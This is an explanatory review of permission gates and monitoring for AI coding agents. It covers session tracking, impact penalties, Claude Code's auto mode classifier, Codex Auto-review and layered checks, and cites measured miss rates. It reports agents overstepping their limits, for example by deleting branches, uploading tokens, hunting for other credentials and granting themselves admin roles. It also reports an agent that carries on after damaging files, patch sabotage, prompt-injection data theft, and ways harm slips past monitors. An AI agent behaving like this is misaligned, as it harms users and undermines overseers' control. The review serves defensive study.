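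Detection has also improved. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts covered only 72 scenarios.

### Keeping track of a session

A gate can track a session with a single number, the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a design of this kind:

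- level after a call = max(level before the call, sensitivity of the data the call returned)

The gate blocks an outgoing call if the level is higher than the destination is allowed to receive. Suppose the levels run from 0 for public data to 3 for restricted data. An agent reads a public manual, and the level stays at 0. It then makes a permitted query to a customer database, and the level rises to 2. When it tries to write to an outsider who is allowed to receive only public data, the gate blocks the message.

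In this design the level never falls, so an agent that has read one confidential record can't later send the outsider even an unrelated meeting reminder. "This session has read confidential data" is a coarse category too, although it describes the session's history rather than a single call. *OpenAgentFlow* also considers what a message contains and where its contents came from, which would let the reminder through. These checks are harder to do reliably, because a language model can paraphrase a record without repeating any of its exact values.

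*RATION* (2026) tracks quantities instead. It uses records of similar past tasks to limit which tools an agent may use, how many write or execute calls it may make, and how much text it may process. It also takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as the only address the agent may email. A count of writes can reveal that an agent is doing far more than the task normally needs. The count would miss the posting of the customer's phone number, which took one read and one write, but a limit on where the agent may post would catch it.

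### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested session tracking on the same 2,158 recorded runs they used to study prior-state capture, all from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent has read data, their session guard treats any call that could send information out as R4 and requests approval, unless every destination is on an approved list.

Attackers' instructions were present in 949 of the runs, and the attackers achieved their goal in 47 of these. Waghmare and Sufi could attribute the result to a particular call in 29 of those 47. They then counted how often each rule would have required approval for that call.

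| Rule for asking | Attack actions covered, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reads as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that the whole gain over the read/write rule depends on treating web reads as possible exposure. All 11 additional cases came from one set of tasks in a simulated workplace chat. The replay is therefore good evidence that a call labeled "read" can matter for disclosure, but weak evidence for session tracking in general.

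The increase in requests also depends on the kind of task. Nine extra requests is an increase of only 0.5%, but 1,112 of the benign runs were customer service tasks, in which each rule produced 1,819 requests. In the other 97 runs, the number of requests rose from 76 to 85. In the chat tasks alone, it rose from 34 to 47, or 38%. A company whose agents often combine messages with web pages would probably see an increase closer to 38%.

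Waghmare and Sufi didn't rerun any of the tasks, so the replay shows where a gate would have required a person's approval, but not what would have happened next. After a refusal, the agent might have given up or found another way to do the same thing. The person might also have approved the call. If people caught dangerous requests at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test, requiring approval for all 29 actions would have stopped about four of them.

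### How well models predict later effects

A gate can judge a combination of actions from the session's history, but judging a delayed effect or a trigger requires a prediction. An inaction rollout shows the effect of the storage rule, because S3 deletes the 900 files while the agent does nothing. It also shows the effect of the edited settings file if the model includes the deployment software. But a rollout after a read shows no disclosure, because the simulated agent never posts anything. The measure registers that harm only when the agent proposes the post.

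As with the open door, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to remove the storage rule before the next run.

Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of their gridworlds, but nobody has one of a company's software and staff, so recent guardrails use a language model to predict what an action will do. SafePred's model describes an action's immediate result and its likely effect on the rest of the task. It then checks both against written safety policies and advises the agent to revise risky actions.

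Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 computer tasks, 44 of which involved long-term risks such as storing passwords unencrypted. On those 44, the agent followed the policies in 41 tasks (93.2%) without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so the advantage of prediction was three tasks. A guardrail that judged only the current state had no effect on compliance. The reported 35% success rate on long-term tasks appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent succeeded on 11 of the 44 long-term tasks with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

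Later evidence is less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict safety-rule violations in recorded runs, at the current action and up to five actions ahead. Several models caught a much smaller share of the violations when predicting beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high, but accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 8 of 100 actions are violations, a model that never predicts one is right 92% of the time.

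Zhao and colleagues also used predictions to block actions while agents worked. On office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents tested by about 3 to 10 points out of 100 and required about six times as much text processing on average. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

To find out why blocking helped, they altered the predictions. These are the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the office tasks:

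| Basis for blocking and feedback | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict, irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the predictions produced the highest safety score, presumably because most actions are safe and the reversed verdicts blocked them. The agent completed very little, so it had few chances to break a rule. Trying each action in a copy of the system replaced the gate's predictions with real results, but violations still occurred. A correct answer about one action doesn't show what the agent will do several actions later.

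### Deciding which later effects count

Nearly every action also has remote effects that no one can foresee. If an agent restarts a booking server one second late, a different customer may get the last seat on a flight, and both customers' lives may change as a result. A model that can't predict such effects makes the same forecast of them with and without the restart, so they add nothing to the penalty. An impact measure can therefore cover only an action's foreseeable consequences, however long its rollouts are.

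Chance makes the comparison harder even over short periods. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should neither interfere on those occasions nor break the vase itself on the others. To do this, it would have to compare its action with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same chance events, but the researchers don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

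Even among foreseeable effects, someone must decide which ones matter. Krakovna and colleagues propose that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A broken vase is a loss because nobody can put flowers in it. Their measure rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. Without chance events, it is:

- future-task reward = β × D × the sum, over all tasks i, of F(i) × Vᵢ
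- Vᵢ = γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Nᵢ is the number of steps task i would take from the current state, and Nᵢ′ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing since the start. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β is again the weight.

The maximum prevents interference. If a person is going to eat the sushi anyway, any future task that needs the sushi has an infinite Nᵢ′ and a value of 0, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi. If the agent breaks a vase that would have survived, Nᵢ becomes infinite and the agent loses the value of every task that needs the vase. In the gridworld tests, the exact version without this comparison took the sushi in every episode, while the version with it never did. Both versions avoided the side effects in the vase and box environments.

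This approach can cover the eighth harmful call among the 1,000 deletes, where a program needed a file before anyone could restore it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely future tasks, and one is to pay the staff by midnight. With β and D equal to 1 and γ very close to 1, deleting the payroll file lowers the reward by 0.01, even though a snapshot would bring the file back tomorrow. If payroll instead has a 30% chance of being the next task, the reward falls by 0.3.

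F therefore determines which later effects count, and by how much. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability and suggested learning the probabilities from human feedback in future work. For a gate, an organization could list likely tasks, which is probably easier than weighting every possible state of its systems. But the list must include tasks that depend on secrecy, such as announcing a merger before competitors hear about it. Otherwise, emailing the merger plans to a stranger would leave every listed task possible and carry no penalty.

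## Judging each call in context with a model

A forecast of an action's consequences doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Some newer gates therefore give a language model both the proposed call and the user's instructions, so it can judge impact and authorization together. The best documented is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks calls in place of the user.

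Anthropic designed auto mode partly around incidents from an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote Git branches. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior.

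### Three tiers

Auto mode sorts every call before the classifier gets involved:

| Tier | Calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't modify anything, such as file reads and text searches, and calls that the user has chosen to always allow | The call runs |
| 2 | Writing or editing files inside the project folder | The call runs |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the machine | The classifier decides |

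Tiers 1 and 2 are still categories. They depend on the tool's name, the user's rules and the file's location, not on what the call would do.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control and because checking each one would slow down routine coding. The first reason is about reversibility, and it holds only if someone reviews an edit before it takes effect. In the earlier example, editing a settings file immediately started a deployment. If that file were in the project folder, the edit would belong to tier 2 and be exempt.

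Auto mode sets aside a user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let almost any action skip the classifier. Narrower rules still apply. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument the user didn't anticipate, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

### What the classifier reads

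The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, and the tool results, because attackers plant instructions there. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

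Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that responds to "cancel my job" by proposing to cancel job abc123 looked up that job or guessed.

The fast first check has instructions to block when in doubt. The slower second check gets the same input plus an instruction to reason carefully. It can clear a call that the first check flagged.

Both checks are supposed to judge a call by its real effect instead of its text. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the whole line counts as one action. A request authorizes only what it states, so anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorized. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix.

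More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs, and production deployments. These are also categories, but they describe effects, so the classifier has to work out whether a particular command fits. Anthropic now divides the rules into hard ones, which no request can override, and soft ones, which a user can override by describing the exact action. The rule against sending confidential data outside is a hard one. Under a soft rule, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

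In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hits a login error and starts searching for other access tokens instead of asking the user. This resembles the PocketOS deletion, which happened in a different coding tool. Stopping the agent when it began searching would have protected the PocketOS database, even if the gate had no information about the volume.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

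| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the needless stops but more than doubles the misses. Suppose the same rates held for the 1,000 delete calls, 8 of them harmful. On average, the fast check alone would stop about 84 harmless calls and miss 0.5 harmful ones, while both checks together would stop 4 and miss 1.4. Adding the second check would then be worthwhile only if missing one harmful call were less bad than about 97 needless stops.

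A needless block usually does little harm in auto mode, because the agent learns the reason and looks for another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If 8.5% of harmless calls were blocked, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls, compared with 5,000 if 0.4% were blocked.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

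In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but mistakenly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, one user had asked it to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Predicting perfectly what each call would do wouldn't have prevented these errors. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

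### A test with ambiguous requests

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete old stored files, or delete Git branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named a target, how many items they could match, and whether they concerned a low-risk or high-risk environment. For each request, an answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

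The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues called an action unsafe if it affected any item not on the list.

| How auto mode treated the action | Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran it without review, as an edit inside the project | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Sent it to the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
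| Total | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The classifier didn't cover edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Agents made many of these edits because the test environment lacked the usual command. An agent that couldn't find the command for deleting stored files would open the file that listed them and remove the entries. It reached the same result through a tool in a different category, though it wasn't trying to evade the gate. In most companies, removing a line from a local list wouldn't delete anything by itself. But some teams describe their servers in project files, and software changes the real servers to match.

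The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance. The second figure is somewhat too high because the agent sometimes retried a blocked restart one service at a time. Turning on auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

The classifier did react to signs of scale and risk. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the chores explain part of that gap. In the high-risk environments, auto mode blocked 34.8% of safe actions, up from 9.2%, but still missed 74.7% of unsafe ones, down from 88.1%. These results are roughly what one would expect if the classifier treated large batches and production systems as suspicious without identifying which items belonged to the user.

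### Why 17% and 81% don't conflict

The two miss rates come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected actions that had alarmed someone during ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items next to each other. Ji and colleagues point this out when they warn against comparing the rates.

They also define a false negative differently. Ji and colleagues' answer key records whether an action was authorized but not how severe it was, so canceling a colleague's abandoned job in a test queue counts as much as deleting production data. If a false negative had to involve serious harm, many of the 115 allowed actions wouldn't qualify.

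A later experiment suggests that much of the difficulty came from rules that the requests left out. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same 128 tasks to recent versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and another coding agent, Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions that the answer key forbade, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The request didn't mention this limit, so a reviewer couldn't have enforced it.

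Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed, rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
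| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both kinds of error, which stricter or looser instructions to a classifier usually can't do. It helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A person who asks for a quick cleanup probably won't list every owner, environment and component the agent should leave alone.

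The samples are small, and the decisions vary. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### The comparison with human reviewers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the default for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

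The company argued mainly that people review prompts badly. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Users do refuse more often when they have more to consider, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many users avoid prompts altogether, starting 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them.

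The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. The testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases, the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved. The testers caught six of the commands that the classifier missed. The testers also got worse as a session went on, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

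But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and presumably nothing in the session seemed to request them. So we can learn little from the test about misread consent, which caused most of the misses in March. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the sessions for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

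These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. The overall rates would then be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic didn't give the actual shares of sessions flagged. Users also chose their mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who don't.

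Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if agents run longer without interruption. But it published its misses and hired outside testers, and the gap in the tester experiment is too large to dismiss easily. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### From the command to its circumstances

In August, Anthropic described two checks that give the classifier facts about the state of the world. One is the Git status check mentioned earlier, which matters for commands like `git reset --hard`. This command restores tracked files to the last commit, so it discards nothing if they haven't changed since then, but could erase a day's work if they have. A label such as "destructive Git command" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

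The classifier's input also shows whether a push or a proposed code change would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one could be a leak. In both checks, the gate's decision starts to depend on the circumstances of the call as well as the call itself.

Some evidence suggests that such context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository's visibility, its Git status and the rules for handling data, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That result includes attacks Anthropic had seen, but the classifier also improved on a set Apollo had kept secret. The test doesn't show how much each addition contributed.

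Context also mattered in some of the incidents that Anthropic says auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Scale mattered in a third, where Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

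Much of the remaining context is guesswork based on names. By default, the classifier treats any server or environment with "prod" in its name as sensitive. That would help with a database called "bookings-prod", but not with the PocketOS volume, whose ID was a string of letters and digits. An organization can describe its important systems in plain language in the settings, but someone has to write the description and keep it current.

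The classifier could get some of these facts from tool results if it were able to read them. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common checking procedure and several models. Even when given the rules, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because the command contained the job's ID but not its owner. When the models could also read the earlier tool results, they missed 4%. Hiding tool results from Anthropic's classifier protects it against planted instructions, but also makes a clear rule harder to apply.

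The classifier also can't evaluate code that isn't in the conversation. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, to remove old build files and rebuild the program. The cleanup step deletes only those files in one project, but in the other it also deletes the source code and its history. The difference is in a project file whose contents don't appear in the command.

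Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden this way. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with one that received a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both setups used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent, so the 62.7% isn't a measurement of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. On a broader set of tasks, where the harm was often easier to see, the rate fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

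Willison raised a similar problem with outside code. A software package's instructions might tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals data. The command would look like ordinary setup, and Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would recognize the theft.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent reviews requests that would otherwise interrupt the user. The feature differs most from auto mode in which calls it reviews.

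| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, and edits inside the project | Anything that the sandbox and the approval settings already allow |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and outside tools whose hints or settings require approval |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Left out | Included |
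| Additional facts | Claude Code supplies some, such as Git status | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Limit on blocked calls | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* confirms that the feature doesn't review commands that can run inside the sandbox. Auto-review therefore doesn't close the gap described earlier for commands that wipe out unsaved work in the project folder. Codex still uses the Model Context Protocol's hints to decide which calls to outside tools need approval, so a false "read-only" label could keep a call from being reviewed.

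Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%, which came from real cases. In the Anthropic-commissioned test where all 720 attacks on auto mode failed, 5.83% of attacks on Codex with Auto-review succeeded. But OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published those results.

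The products also differ in how they combine impact with authorization. OpenAI says that Auto-review can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high but the user has given sufficient authorization. This helps explain why Codex missed 78 of 84 forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' original runs. (In that test, Codex also reviewed commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally do.)

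In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In its explanations for 15 of those 16 approvals, it described the action as reversible, small or limited in scope. Yang and colleagues count the 16 approvals as errors and recommend that approval rules specify how to weigh a lack of authorization against low risk.

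## A middle ground: layered checks and graded penalties

A numerical penalty specifies how much weight to give risk relative to usefulness, which a written approval rule often leaves open. Relative reachability and attainable utility both provide such penalties, but they require a predictive model, and nobody has one for a company's systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the predictions with assessments from other models.

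### A penalty made of opinions

At each step, the agent has several candidate actions and one conservative default, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. The agent's own score, U(s, a), measures how useful it considers action a in state s. Several weaker models, called overseers, also score every candidate. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, then:

- penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, default)|
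- adjusted score = U(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest adjusted score, and the default wins ties. Suppose an agent rates deleting old logs at 0.9 and leaving them alone, the default, at 0.5. Three overseers give the deletion 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and each gives the default 0.9. The penalty is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. With λ at 0.2, the deletion scores 0.7, so the agent deletes the logs. With λ at 0.5, the deletion scores 0.4, so the agent leaves them alone.

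This penalty measures how differently the overseers rate two actions, not what anyone can still achieve afterward, so it misses any effects the overseers miss. Because it takes the absolute value of the difference, it also penalizes actions the overseers prefer to the default.

Nobody has to choose λ in advance. After each action, the method observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

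- next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α (alpha) is the harm rate the operator will tolerate, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one action in ten is harmful.

The same reasoning leads to a guarantee. Above some value, λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the agent always takes the default. If the default never does harm, λ then falls. It can't climb more than one adjustment above λ̄, which limits how far the harms can run ahead of the target. If λ₀ is the starting weight, then after T actions:

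- average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11/T, or 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

### What the experiments found

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each judging one concern such as honesty or fairness. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

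| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In this game, halving the violations reduced the agent's reward only slightly. In a second game, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the agent kept only 76% of its reward.

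The setup favored the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the controller got feedback immediately after every action. The default was the option with the fewest violations by that count, so it was safe by definition. A gate in front of a company's database has neither immediate feedback nor a default that is guaranteed to be safe.

One test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite and an agent with secret instructions to sabotage some of its patches. With a 10% target, the share of cases in which sabotaged patches got through fell from 55.0% to 9.7%, but the share of issues solved also fell, from 29.0% to 15.3%.

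Adjusting the weight seems better than fixing it when the danger varies. Overman and Bayati built a gridworld where an agent must avoid animals that are common in summer and rare in winter. The version with an adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for attainable utility with a fixed weight, at nearly the same violation rate (about 23%). In the winter example, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps at a time, although there was little to harm.

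### Where the guarantee stops

The method needs someone to observe the harm. If reports arrive late but always within D steps, the bound grows by only D/T. But if nobody notices a harmful deletion, the method records a loss of 0 and becomes more permissive. The agent's own account can't replace an observer. In the reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

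The default must also be safe, and doing nothing isn't always safe, as with the car on the winding road. An agent that stops after dropping an old database table but before loading its replacement leaves customers with no table.

The overseers must also be able to tell harmful actions from the default. Let B be the largest gain in usefulness that any action offers over the default, and κ (kappa) the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A weight of B/κ is then enough to prevent every harmful action. If the overseers get worse at telling them apart and κ halves, that weight doubles, and the agent gives up more harmless actions. If they score a harmful action exactly like the default, κ is 0 and no weight can prevent that action.

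Finally, the guarantee applies to the average loss. A 1% target allows about 100 fully harmful actions in 10,000. Since no loss can exceed 1, destroying a company's only database may count the same as deleting one useful file. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

### A layered gate

A gate that examines individual actions can combine the partial solutions from earlier sections, running simple checks first and more demanding ones only where they are needed. Some evidence supports each part of the design proposed below, but nobody has tested the parts together.

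| Check | What it establishes | Error it mainly removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Whether a sandbox makes this category of call harmless | Needless stops on routine calls | Setup, and no coverage of outside tools |
| Arguments and state | What the call would touch right now | Both kinds, where calls share a label but differ in effect | Lookups, and rules that someone must write |
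| Recovery path | Whether someone could undo the call | Needless stops on reversible calls | Storage, and tested undo steps |
| Scale | How many things would change, including dependents | Missed mass changes | Dry runs, and a map of dependencies |
| Session history | What the agent has already read and done | Missed combinations | More stops after sensitive reads |
| Review by a model or person | Whether the user wanted this | Missed unauthorized calls, and needless stops from the other checks | Time, computing power and attention |

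A call runs immediately if isolation makes it harmless, but the gate still records it so that later session checks can take it into account. Any other call runs without review only if the state check finds nothing forbidden, a recovery path exists (or the call changes nothing), the scale is below a limit, and the session history raises no concern. Otherwise, it goes to review.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current task, the user's rules and each tool's defaults into one decision: allow, prompt or deny. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a gate that runs reversible calls through a buffer and by default sends irreversible ones to a person. An irreversible call can skip this step only if someone has verified the agent's instructions for that particular tool and target.

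The sandbox in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets a command, and any script it starts, change files only in the working directory and reach the internet only through a proxy. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both restrictions because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing removed 84% of permission prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. Anthropic has since revised its designs because of failures along permitted outbound paths, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

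The isolation check shouldn't clear every action a sandbox permits, because a sandbox doesn't protect unsaved work inside the project folder. The check can clear reads and changes to throwaway files, but it should send changes to real work on to the recovery check.

**Arguments and state.** *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, with no language model. It used four such rules, and one of them, which checks whether a cancellation is allowed, produced most of the improvement in task success. A few well-chosen rules may be enough. If a rule crashes, the gate lets the call run to avoid needless stops, but a gate that protects a production database should send the call to review instead. Waghmare and Sufi add that a rule should lower a call's risk class only when the call matches a specific safe form, not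 because it contains no dangerous words.

**Recovery path and scale.** The evidence for recovery checks is mixed. Saved copies restored files reliably in small tests, but POLAR's gains may have come from refusing most changes. For scale, *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* shows one way the probabilities in a blast radius could be estimated. Its system simulates a repair and counts a service as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. A service degraded for three minutes of a ten-minute simulation gets 0.3. This number is a share of time, not a probability, and it is only as good as the simulation.

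In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a check that tracked what the agent had read earlier in the session caught 11 more attack actions than a read/write rule did. The additional catches all came from one simulated workplace.

A reviewing model can ask a question about a call as well as run or block it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trained a small model to choose among execute, ask and refuse. The model ran 5.0% of the calls it should have asked about, and asked questions about 5.1% of the calls it should have run. For Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general model tested, the figures were 14.8% and 13.5%. The small model had the advantage of training on labels of the same kind as those in the test. On an email service left out of its training, its error rates rose to 7.7% and 16.5%. Each review took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for each of the agent's steps.

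The operator can also make this model more cautious without retraining it. It gives a probability to each answer, and unless "refuse" is at least as likely as both others, the call runs if:

- P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ τ

The value of τ that minimized the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for a password manager but 0.38 for a ticketing system.

### Whether the layers fail together

A second check helps little if it misses the same calls as the first. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in misses on 560 actions that a gate should block.

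| Combination | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Models from different companies also tended to miss the same actions, which favors a gate that combines fixed rules with a model over one that uses several models. But the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, and on another team's collection of risky commands, the rules' misses overlapped noticeably with the models'. Yang doesn't claim to have shown that rules and models fail independently. The test also had no human reviewers and no attacker adapting to the gate.

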